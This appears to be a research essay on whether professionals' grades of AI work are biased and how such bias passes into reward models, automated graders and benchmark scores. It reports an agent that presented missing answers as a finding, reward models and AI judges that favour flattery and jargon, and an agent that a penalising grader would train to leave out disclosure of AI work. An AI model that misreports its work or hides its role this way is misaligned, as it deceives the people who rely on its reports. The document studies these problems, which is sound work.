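Law professors, by contrast, preferred AI answers from the start. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) worked with 16 contract law professors from 14 US law schools. The professors wrote the kind of questions students ask after class, and each then answered ten questions written by others. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, some between two AI answers, and each time chose the answer they would rather give to a student.

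The 16 professors chose the AI's answers over their colleagues' about 75% of the time, and each professor did so at least 56% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

A prejudice against AI would have lowered the 75%, so it can't explain this result. But the professors had little to fear from the technology, since 15 of the 16 had tenure and answering questions after class is a small part of their job. The experiment shows that experts can prefer AI work to their colleagues' work, but it is a weak test of how threatened graders behave.

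Rivalry might have pushed the figure up, since the professors were judging other specialists in a small field, and each vote for the AI lowered a colleague's win rate. But to act on rivalry, they had to know which answer was the colleague's. They had been told that praise such as "This is a great question!" wasn't a reliable sign of the AI, because many of the human answers included it too. Flags for harm also ranged from 1% for one professor's answers to 39.75% for another's. General hostility toward colleagues would have produced a more even spread, so rivalry probably had little influence.

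The professors may have had another interest in the result, because they apparently co-wrote the paper, and a surprising result makes a better paper. The co-authors include 16 professors from 14 law schools other than Stanford, the same numbers as the participants. Blinding limits this motive too, but only to the extent that the professors couldn't recognise the AI.

Length is a stronger alternative explanation. The researchers told the models to stay within the usual length of the professors' sample answers, which Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* mentions as evidence of care. But the two answers in a pair could still differ in length, and length was the best predictor of which one won. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival (on a logarithmic scale) had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. The AI still won more often than length and six other surface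 features predicted, so length explains only part of its advantage.

The researchers also asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to avoid research. The 75% therefore compares AI with a professor's quick reply, and a professor with half an hour and a library might do much better. The judging was quick too, taking about 45 seconds per comparison in the researchers' trial runs. That is enough time to see which answer is clearer but perhaps not to notice a subtle legal mistake, so the 3.53% may be too low.

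Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors shared a professional standard because they agreed more often than a calculated minimum. That minimum is too easy to beat. Suppose ten professors choose between two answers by tossing coins and split five to five. Of the 45 pairs, 20 agree, or 44%. The researchers' formula gives a minimum of zero for an even split, so the coin tosses would also pass.

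A fairer benchmark is how often two professors would agree if each chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time, whatever the answers said:

*expected agreement = 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.64*

Actual agreement was about 77% on policy questions, 68% on questions about particular cases and statutes, and 65% on the other two types. The professors clearly shared a standard for policy questions. For the rest, most of their agreement could have come from a common liking for the AI's answers. Professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer when the other judges had also rated it highly, which is better evidence of a shared standard.

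### Translators and crowd raters

Machine translation researchers met the same problem several years earlier. In 2018, a team at Microsoft reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues re-examined that result in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). Professional translators saw a gap in favor of the human translations, which less expert raters had largely missed. Raters also noticed the gap more when they read whole documents instead of isolated sentences.

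The translators had a stake in the outcome, so their preference alone wouldn't have shown that the machine translations were worse. But the researchers also counted errors and found significantly fewer in the human translations, which gave the translators' lower opinion of the machine a basis that other people could check.

Fischer and Läubli (2020) got a more mixed result in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* They mixed human and machine translations within the same documents and asked professional translators to flag errors and correct the text without knowing which was which. The machine-translated sentences needed more editing in two of the three language pairs. But wrong terminology, omissions and typographical problems affected about as many human-translated sentences as machine-translated ones. The researchers would have missed this similarity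 if they had looked for errors only in the machine translations.

Both experiments predate today's language models, so they say little about how good machine translation is now. Their method is still useful.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Most evaluators can start by checking how closely graders agree, because they often already collect several grades for each piece of work. They first need to know how much experts normally disagree. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a case in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.58 with the others', where 1 would mean identical marks. Experts therefore disagree quite a lot in ordinary grading, so disagreement about AI work isn't in itself a sign of bias.

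High agreement doesn't rule out bias, because graders who share a prejudice also agree. A better approach is to measure agreement on the AI work separately. If lawyers take two points off every AI memo, the ranking of those memos doesn't change. So if they agree on the ranking of AI memos as much as on the ranking of human memos, they are responding to the content, though they may still be taking off the two points. If they agree only that the AI memos are bad, the source may matter more to them than the content.

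Graders' bias against AI work can show up in the errors they report, if other experts who don't know the source check each one. Suppose lawyers report 40 errors in AI memos and 20 in human ones, and the checkers confirm 20 of the AI errors and 18 of the human ones. Half the complaints about the AI memos were unfounded, compared with a tenth of those about the human memos, which points to bias. If the checkers had confirmed 36 of the AI errors instead, the lawyers would have been equally reliable about both.

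The checkers should also search for errors that the graders missed, in case the graders read memos they suspect are AI-written more closely than the others. This test works well for law, translation and code, where someone can look up a case or run a program. It is less useful for fiction, where people can disagree about whether a sentence is a fault.

Graders' guesses about who wrote a passage help show whether recognising AI work affects their judgments. The most informative graders are those who mistook AI work for human work. If the trained writers who thought a person had written the AI's passage rejected it as often as everyone else did, recognition could hardly explain their choices. But graders who fail to recognise AI may also be less attentive readers, so a difference between the two groups could reflect skill instead of prejudice.

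Swapping the labels on identical text is the strongest test. Half the difference between the swapped-label and true-label results, in log-odds, measures source bias, and their average measures the preference for the text itself:

*preference for the text = (true + swapped) ÷ 2*

Suppose trained writers choose an AI passage 20% of the time with true labels and 35% of the time with swapped ones. The log-odds are −1.39 and −0.62, which average about −1.00, or 27%. The label matters, but the writers still clearly prefer the human passages. If they instead chose the AI passage 80% of the time with swapped labels, the average would be zero, and the whole preference would come from the labels.

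The test can go wrong if graders recognise the AI's style and don't believe the human label. They would then penalise the AI passage under either label, and their prejudice would look like a high standard. Asking them afterwards whether they believed the labels helps, but using AI work they can't easily recognise is better. The fine-tuned passages from the writers' experiment would be a good choice, because the writers chose them 58% of the time without labels and Pangram flagged almost none of them. If true labels cut the 58% to 40%, the drop would show roughly how large a penalty the writers apply when they are certain that AI wrote a passage. Comparing that drop with their much stronger preference for human writing in the first round would show how much of that preference recognition could have caused.

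## What biased grades do to a model in training

A developer may train a model on a low grade whether the grader had high standards or was prejudiced. Prejudice doesn't always damage the model, though. The effect depends largely on what the graders compared and whether they were biased in the same direction.

### From choices to a reward model

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better legal memos. The model answers the same request twice, and a lawyer chooses the better memo. The developer collects thousands of these choices and trains a reward model on them. The reward model takes a memo as input and outputs a single number, called the reward. The training data doesn't include a correct reward for any memo, only which memo in each pair the lawyer chose.

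To get from choices to numbers, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give it in this form:

*probability of preferring A to B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)*

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a margin of 0.85 gives 70%, and a margin of 2.2 gives 90%. The margin is the log-odds of the preference.

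The reward model's first rewards are more or less arbitrary. For each pair of memos, the software uses the formula to calculate the probability of the lawyer's actual choice, then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability slightly. If lawyers choose memos like A over memos like B 70% of the time, the margin settles near 0.85. Because the reward model works from the text, it can also score memos that no lawyer has read. The developer then trains the memo-writing model to produce memos with higher rewards.

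The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Suppose the lawyer takes a constant penalty *c* off every memo that a machine wrote. If a machine wrote both memos, then:

*σ((reward of A − c) − (reward of B − c)) = σ(reward of A − reward of B)*

In the usual arrangement, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the grader compares two answers from a language model. If a lawyer dislikes all AI answers equally, the penalty cancels and does no damage, because the lawyer makes the same choices as a colleague with no prejudice.

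### Three ways a penalty gets through

When the lawyer compares an AI memo with a colleague's, the penalty applies only to the AI memo, so the human memo has an advantage of *c*. If *c* is 0.69, the source bias in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the lawyer chooses the human memo 67% of the time when the two are equally good. The reward model's input doesn't include who wrote each memo, so it can predict these choices only by learning to distinguish human from machine prose and giving human prose higher scores.

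A reward model that recognises good writing is hard to distinguish from one that recognises human writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited, treating each edited version as better than the AI's draft. They then tested how often the model's preference between two texts matched people's. On the same pairs, they tested how often people preferred the text that the AI detector Pangram rated as less like AI writing. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

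| Pairs compared | Reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Two human texts | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Two AI texts, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The detector could score 100% in the first row only if the human text counted as the better one in every pair. The reward model could therefore have done almost as well there just by spotting AI prose. It had evidently learned something about quality too, because it beat the detector by 20 points on pairs of human texts. It scored only 51% on pairs of AI texts, but no system in the test scored above 60% on those, perhaps because the public's tastes vary so much.

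A constant penalty also matters when a developer uses scores to choose training data. Suppose AI answers in law and medicine both deserve an average of 6.5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the developer keeps every answer that scores at least 7. If doctors grade fairly and lawyers take a point off each AI answer, the developer keeps about 3,700 of 10,000 medical answers but only 1,600 of 10,000 legal ones. The penalty doesn't change how the legal answers rank, so the developer still keeps the best ones, but the model has less than half as much law to learn from. If the pool also contains human answers, the developer will keep a lawyer's answer that deserves a 7 and drop an AI answer that deserves a 7.5.

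Chakrabarty and colleagues openly assigned some scores by source. When they retrained their reward model, they gave 10 points to each of 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors and 7.5 to each of 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students. The retrained model gave other passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, and passages that AI models had written from short prompts median scores of 4.8 to 6.6. The award-winning authors probably did write better, but the gap isn't independent evidence of that, because their training paragraphs got 10s based on who wrote them.

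The same team used a safer rule to filter an AI's edits to its own drafts. They discarded any edit that scored lower than the AI's first draft. A constant penalty would lower both scores equally, so it couldn't change which edits they kept.

A penalty can also affect training when both texts come from a model, if graders attach it to some feature of the text. Suppose lawyers have learned to associate numbered lists with AI, and they prefer whichever memo has fewer of them. Their choices don't record that the lists only reminded them of AI, so the reward model learns to score memos with lists lower. The memo-writing model then learns to avoid lists even where one would help the client.

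Bharadwaj and colleagues documented this process for features that people seemed to favor. They examined 2,500 examples from a popular collection of training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer only 54.4% of the time. They then tested four reward models trained on the collection, using pairs of answers rewritten to differ mainly in their use of jargon. The reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on more than half of these pairs, mostly because they favored jargon far more often than people did. People may have chosen the original answers for the useful technical detail that often comes with jargon, but the reward models had learned to reward the jargon itself.

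People do want some of the features that reward models favor. The same reward models strongly preferred answers formatted as lists, as did the human judges, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

*WorldPM* (2025) reports that reward models at first rely on style more than the people who supplied the choices did, and that the difference shrinks as the models and their training data grow. Scaling therefore brings a reward model closer to its graders, but this doesn't help if the graders themselves penalise lists.

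Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always marked as worse. Disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, which hadn't needed correcting. A developer who wants to use this method to remove professionals' prejudices has to know which of their preferences to correct.

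Graders who penalize signs of AI could also work against their own interests. If lawyers keep rejecting memos that sound like AI, the developer ends up with a model that sounds like a lawyer. Clients and the next group of graders would then find it harder to tell its memos from a lawyer's.

### Random errors and shared bias

Reversed choices do less damage than one might expect, as long as they fall at random. Suppose 70% of honest choices favor memo A, but one grader in ten reverses every choice. The recorded share is:

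*0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%*

The reward margin falls about 22%, from 0.85 to 0.66. Memo A still has the higher reward, and the order would flip only if more than half the graders reversed their choices.

With the reversals, a developer would need roughly 60% more comparisons to be confident that graders preferred A at all. The reversals also distort clear preferences more than close ones. If 95% of honest choices favored A, the recorded share would be 86% and the margin would shrink by 38%. The reward model would then underestimate how bad the worst memos were.

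A bias shared by the whole profession can reverse the reward model's ranking of two memos even if no one reverses a choice on purpose. Suppose memo A contains a numbered list, and every lawyer unconsciously lowers its reward by 1.0 for that. The margin falls from 0.85 to −0.15, and lawyers choose A only 46% of the time, so the reward model ranks the worse memo higher.

Adding graders reduces random errors but not shared ones. If each grader independently gets one obvious comparison in ten wrong, a majority vote of three gets about 3% wrong. But if all three are lawyers who dislike lists, the majority vote will also be biased against lists. Collecting more comparisons from such graders only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer. Shared bias is a particular risk with expert graders, because a developer who needs legal judgement hires lawyers, and most practicing lawyers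 have the same kind of livelihood to protect.

The usual statistical model doesn't allow for this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the basic formula assumes that all graders judge in the same way. One common extension adds a number β for each grader:

*probability of preferring A to B = σ(β × (reward of A − reward of B))*

The parameter β describes how reliable a grader is, so it is high for careful graders and low for careless ones. It doesn't necessarily reveal bias, because a lawyer who consistently penalises lists can look perfectly reliable.

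Some evidence suggests that errors in real training data aren't random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers in two datasets leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent graders reversed the majority's verdict about harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These results had nothing to do with threatened livelihoods, and some of the people removed may have held unusual but sincere views. Still, a developer can't assume that graders' errors will average out.

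### Whether graders would lie on purpose

A single threatened grader has little incentive to protect their profession by deliberately choosing the worse answer. If a lawyer supplied 500 of a developer's 100,000 comparisons and reversed them all, a 70% preference would appear in the data as 69.8%, and the reward margin would shrink by about 1%. The lawyer would also risk losing work that pays about $1,720 for a 20-hour week at Mercor's average rate.

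Crude lying is also easy to detect. If two honest lawyers each choose the better memo 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of pairs. A lawyer who reversed every choice would agree with an honest colleague on 42%, and a hundred shared pairs would usually be enough to reveal the difference. A lawyer who reversed one choice in ten would agree on 56.4%. Detecting that would take more than 7,000 shared pairs, but lying that rarely has even less effect on the model.

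Checks on agreement therefore discourage a lone saboteur but protect a bias that most graders share. If most lawyers mark down memos with lists, a lawyer who judges them fairly will agree least with the others and may look like the worst grader. Platforms that drop or underpay such people make the data more biased. Graders who want to keep their contracts also have a reason to choose what they think others will choose. Outsiders usually can't tell how closely graders agreed. A review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) found that most major papers on training with human feedback didn't report the level of agreement.

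Whether agreement is the right test depends on why the developer is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes graders who apply the designers' own judgement on their behalf, graders who provide independent evidence about facts, and graders who have a right to decide because they represent the public. It makes sense to check the first kind against the designers. But a lawyer who says whether a clause is enforceable is giving evidence, which is better checked against case law. Removing members of the public because they disagree with the majority would defeat the purpose of asking them.

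The argument from incentives assumes that graders weigh costs and benefits, but experiments suggest that people who train AI often don't. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people played the ultimatum game. In each round, a partner proposed how to split $10, and neither side got anything if the participant refused. The researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group refused more of the unfair offers ($3 or less for the participant) but not more of the fair ones. In a second experiment, people did the same when only others would meet the AI.

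Refusing $3 cost participants only about 0.6 cents on average, because the researchers paid a bonus of 5% of the earnings from one of 24 rounds, picked at random. A grader who could lose a contract has far more at stake.

The team then ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports that people again changed their behavior to make the AI fairer, whether or not they could benefit. When participants returned and learned that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept refusing unfair offers. Telling graders that a batch of marks won't be used in training may therefore not restore their ordinary judgement.

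In a follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to offers from them or from other people. They could have earned more by accepting low offers, which would have taught the AI to do the same, but they still refused unfair ones. The researchers concluded that participants relied more on intuition than calculation.

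These experiments weaken the argument that nobody would bother to influence a model if their effect were tiny or if doing so cost them money. But the participants were making the AI fairer, often at their own expense, which is very different from making it worse to protect a job. A translator who thinks it unfair to replace translators might feel a similar urge to influence the model, but the ultimatum game can't show whether they would act on it.

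People have deliberately mistrained an AI in at least one well-known case. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and the account went offline within 16 hours (Treiman et al., 2023). A lawyer grading memos under contract is in a different position from Tay's users, who were anonymous, had no pay to lose and could see the results immediately.

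The data workers in the Communications Workers of America survey who thought they were training their own replacements were predicting where the work leads, not admitting to false grading. Even workers who said they had resisted AI might have meant that they turned down a project or worked slowly. Better evidence of false grading would be a grader whose recorded choices differed from the opinions they had privately given a colleague, or a group of graders who had agreed to mark a system down.

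Given their incentives, individual paid graders probably lie rarely and do little harm when they do. An organised group would be more dangerous, because its members' choices would all lean the same way and their matching grades could pass agreement checks. An honest bias shared across a profession would have the same effect without any organising.

### Less effort on work credited to AI

Graders who resent a task might also try less hard. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, tested whether crediting work to AI reduces the effort people volunteer. They asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Some participants read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and others that AI-powered marketing software had. At the end, everyone could suggest their own slogan.

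About 26% of people did. The share was 3.4 percentage points lower among those who thought AI had written the slogans, a relative drop of about 13%. Most of the effect came from the Netherlands, where the drop was 4.4 points. In the United States it was about half a point and could have been zero, though the difference between the countries could also be due to chance.

Nikolova and colleagues note that the only similar experiment found the opposite. In a 2025 study by Abel and Johnson, people who thought AI had written a short story later transcribed about 19% more words than people who thought a human had written it. But only participants who had chosen to continue did the transcription, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

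Neither experiment measured how carefully people graded. Suggesting a slogan was optional, and some participants may have skipped it because they thought the software could easily write more. The closest equivalents in paid grading are tasks the contract doesn't require, such as explaining a choice in detail or pointing out an error that the checklist doesn't mention. If the AI label led graders to do less of this, the developer would lose some of the most useful feedback from experts.

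If graders also chose less carefully, their β would fall. Halving a lawyer's β turns a 70% preference into a 60% one. That weakens the signal without favoring either memo, so lower effort is less harmful than a shared dislike of some feature. It can still put one field at a disadvantage. If lawyers lose interest and doctors don't, the reward model will distinguish good answers from bad ones more sharply in medicine than in law.

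### Rewarding honest answers

Economists have studied how to get honest reports when nobody can check whether they are true. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two kinds of payment that could apply to human feedback. Output-agreement schemes pay people when their answers match. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and pays more for answers that are more common than predicted.

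Like any agreement check, output agreement is weak when graders share a bias, because they earn more by keeping it. The truth serum is better at rewarding an honest minority view, but it pays people to report what they believe, so a lawyer who sincerely thinks every AI memo is poor would still be paid for biased grades.

Another approach is to change how the developer combines the feedback, so that lying brings no advantage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) first proves that some existing methods reward lying. One of its examples, adapted here to legal memos, has one grader who cares only about brevity and another who cares only about citations. Memo A is worth 0.5 to each of them. Memo B is very short and cites nothing, so it is worth 0.75 to the first grader and nothing to the second. If both are honest, A wins with a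 total of 1.0 against 0.75. If the first grader pretends to dislike citations as much as they like brevity, their reported value for A falls to zero, the total for A falls to 0.5, and B wins. The first grader gains 0.25 by lying, and the second loses 0.5.

In the worst case, a single dishonest grader can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. Methods that fully protect against dishonesty can also perform poorly. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any method that makes honesty the best policy for each of *k* graders in every situation will, in some cases, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction.

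They compromise by estimating each grader's preferences separately and using the median for each feature. If five graders value citations at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. If the last grader claimed 500 instead of 5, the median would still be 3, but the average would jump from 3.4 to 102.4. The method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the model that does best under the least favorable plausible values. Under further assumptions, a grader can gain only a little by lying, and the possible gain halves when each grader supplies four times as many comparisons.

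These are mathematical results about simplified graders, whose preferences are weighted sums of known features, and nobody tested the method on real graders. The method also guards against exaggeration more than against bias. In this theory, an honest grader truthfully reports what they want the model to do, so a lawyer who wants it to write bad contracts would be honest in choosing the worse of two contracts. Taking the median would limit that lawyer's influence, but if more than half the lawyers penalise numbered lists, the median lawyer does too.

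### Bias in automated graders

Developers increasingly use AI models as graders, and human bias can reach these models in several ways. A developer may train the automated grader on professionals' choices, which makes it a reward model with all the problems described above. Or the developer may test several ready-made models and keep the one that agrees most often with professionals. If the professionals penalise AI work, the developer will keep the model that penalises it in the same way. Professionals may also write the checklist that the automated grader applies.

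An automated grader can also exaggerate a human tendency or have one that people lack. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet pairs of answers that differed mainly in flattery. The models, all since superseded, chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

AI judges can also react to being told that AI did the work, as the 34.3-point swing in the literary style experiment showed. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that requires authors to disclose how they used AI. They changed only the disclosure. One version stated that the authors had used no AI, and others that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research. Another stated that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments,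 analyzed the results and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. The most extreme version stated that AI had done everything.

Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews in October and November 2026. The table shows how far the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell compared with the same papers when the authors disclosed no AI use. These figures come from reviewers that gave a rating without writing a review first.

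| AI reviewer | AI agent did most of the research | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.11 | 2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.14 | 4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.48 | 0.52 |

All six reviewers marked papers down when AI had done everything. For the AI agent, the drop was statistically significant only for Jev, Sonnet and Argon. No reviewer marked papers down significantly for AI help with writing, code or research. Asking the language models to write a review first usually made the penalties smaller.

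Small penalties can still change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. When a single accepted paper disclosed the agent's work, the reviewers with a significant penalty rejected it 8 to 18 percentage points more often than if they had reviewed it again unchanged.

A reviewer may have some reason to trust experiments less when an AI agent ran them, particularly if the reviewer can't check the code. Leysen and colleagues reply that this is a reason to examine the work more closely, not to lower its rating for the disclosure alone. They used only one wording for each kind of disclosure, so the reviewers may also have reacted to other details of the wording. For example, of the disclosures of AI use, only the one in which AI did everything left out a statement that the authors took responsibility for the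 content.

The experiment didn't trace where the penalty came from. The penalty resembles people's tendency to mark work down more when AI did all of it than when AI only helped. But models from the same company behaved differently from one another, so developers can apparently train a capable reviewer with little of this bias.

Leysen and colleagues warn that such a penalty gives authors a reason to understate what AI did. Training could create the same incentive for an AI model. Suppose a developer trains an AI agent to write research reports, using rewards from an automated grader that marks down disclosed AI work. Disclosure then lowers the reward, like the numbered lists in the legal memos, and the agent will score higher by leaving it out. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences collect the disclosure without showing it to the AI reviewer. A developer could likewise remove the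 disclosure before grading and check separately that the agent had included it.

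## Reading test results that rest on professionals' grades

Biased grades can also mislead people who never train a model, because many claims about what AI can do rest on professionals' opinions of its work. Three recent tests give very different impressions. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of office work, professionals compared AI deliverables with those of someone in their own occupation (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a client would accept an AI's work on a freelance project. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group.

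GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% against professionals on GDPval in December 2025 (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). The best model when the test launched that autumn had scored 47.6%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, so its current models would probably do better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% at launch to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. When Epoch tested six models in November 2026, none met the standard for an employee on any task.

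| Test | Graders | What they knew about the source | What they judged | Check on blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in the same occupation | No labels, but style could reveal the AI | Which deliverable was better | None reported |
| Remote Labor Index | Trained workers and subject experts | Which deliverable was the AI's | Whether a reasonable client would accept it | Not blind |
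| Epoch's staff tasks | People grading by hand against Epoch's own standard | Probably that AI did the work | Whether it was good enough for an employee | No blinding mentioned in Epoch's October summary |

### GDPval's blind comparisons

GDPval covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and journalists. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other professionals from the same occupation read the request, ranked unlabeled deliverables and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders knew the work well, but many of them presumably earn their living from it, so they may also have felt threatened by AI.

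Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the style and content unchanged, and they acknowledge that graders may have guessed which model produced each file. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs also contained stray black squares, a flaw that could help graders identify the model. New instructions to the model removed the squares, reduced other formatting errors and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Better work probably explains most of that gain, but some of it could have come from graders no longer recognising the AI. The researchers don't report asking graders to guess the source of each file, which could have separated the two effects.

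The headline score is also easy to misread because it counts ties as successes. If the AI and the professionals are equally good, they split the untied comparisons evenly, and the AI also gets credit for every tie:

*score at parity = (1 + share of ties) ÷ 2*

With 10% ties, parity is 55% rather than 50%. The 47.6% at launch was therefore 7.4 points below parity, not 2.4, and 70.9% is a lead of 15.9 points, not 20.9.

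A GDPval score may come from an automated grader instead of professionals. OpenAI offers one that agreed with professionals 66% of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. It agreed with professionals less when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks. That model and two other AI judges agreed with one another on 72–77% of comparisons, but this doesn't show that professionals would have made the same choices.

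### What a penalty does to a win rate

Suppose an AI system wins 52% of blind comparisons with professionals, with no ties. Most people would call that parity. Now suppose that graders see who made each deliverable, and that this lowers the AI's log-odds by 0.30, as it did in the experiment on literary style:

*log-odds when blind = ln(0.52 ÷ 0.48) = 0.08*

*log-odds with labels = 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22*

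*win rate with labels = σ(−0.22) = 44.5%*

The deliverables are the same, but the AI now loses by 11 percentage points. A newspaper could report the first result as AI catching up with professionals and the second as professionals staying ahead.

The 0.30 penalty comes from members of the public judging imitations of a French writer, and it may not transfer to professional work. An accountant checking a spreadsheet may care less about who made it, or more if they fear for their job. The figure is useful for checking whether a conclusion is fragile, but not for correcting a score. It would lower 70.9% to 64.3%, which would still be a lead unless more than a quarter of the comparisons were ties.

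If graders in a blind test recognise some of the AI's work, part of the penalty can remain. If they recognised it as well as the four reviewers of physics proposals did, about half would remain, and a system that deserved 52% would get about 48%.

Chance also matters when results are near parity. At launch, GDPval's graders made 1,980 comparisons for each model, nine per task. Even if these were all independent, the margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a true blind result of 52% from 50%. The real margin is wider because each set of nine comparisons shares a task.

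### Acceptable to a client

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects, such as animations, architectural plans and product designs, which freelancers had already completed. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three graders compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

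These graders know which deliverable is the AI's. Their training covered common AI faults, such as unreadable text in images, which helps them find real problems but directs their attention to the AI's work. Other instructions push toward leniency, since graders have to judge as a client would rather than by personal taste, and they shouldn't penalise the AI for minor flaws that the freelancer's work also contains.

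Bias probably had little effect on the launch results, because many failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues found that about 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. But graders also faulted 46% for poor quality, which is more a matter of opinion. As models stop making obvious mistakes, more verdicts will depend on opinion, so bias could affect newer scores more than it affected the launch results.

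Mazeika and colleagues also checked passes more thoroughly than failures. They reviewed every deliverable that graders had passed, which could only lower the score. Two of the researchers re-examined comparisons from 50 projects for work that graders had wrongly failed, and found none. With a sample that small, the true share of wrongful failures could still have been as high as 5.8%. The best agent at launch could therefore have had a true score of about 8% instead of 2.5%, though nothing suggests that it did.

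The graders' 94.4% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose two graders each passed a random 2.5% of projects without looking at them:

*expected agreement = 0.975² + 0.025² = 95%*

When graders fail nearly every project, they agree most of the time even if they use different standards. Agreement about which projects deserve to pass would be more informative.

### Good enough for an employee

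Epoch's November test followed a similar one in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt, no human help and roughly the context a new employee would get. Graders used a checklist of what Epoch expects from its staff, and only a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

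The two best models in October averaged 65%, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls "still a failed task". Hong's November tests included the two models that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, and both also fell short of the employee standard.

When work must pass every item on a checklist, slightly harsh grading can greatly lower the pass rate. If a task has 20 items and a grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, flawless work would pass all 20 only 36% of the time. To interpret a pass rate of zero, a reader needs to know how often the employees' own work would pass with the same graders. The October summary shows a chart by one of Epoch's designers beside a cluttered one by Fable 5.1, but it gives no scores for staff. It also says that Epoch would have "rejected or revised" all the AI's work if a person had submitted it.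 Managers often ask competent colleagues to revise their first drafts too, and the models had no chance to revise.

Some evidence suggests that Epoch's staff weren't protecting their jobs, though they may have had a reason to. They removed a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Some of the AI systems' failures were also plain mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

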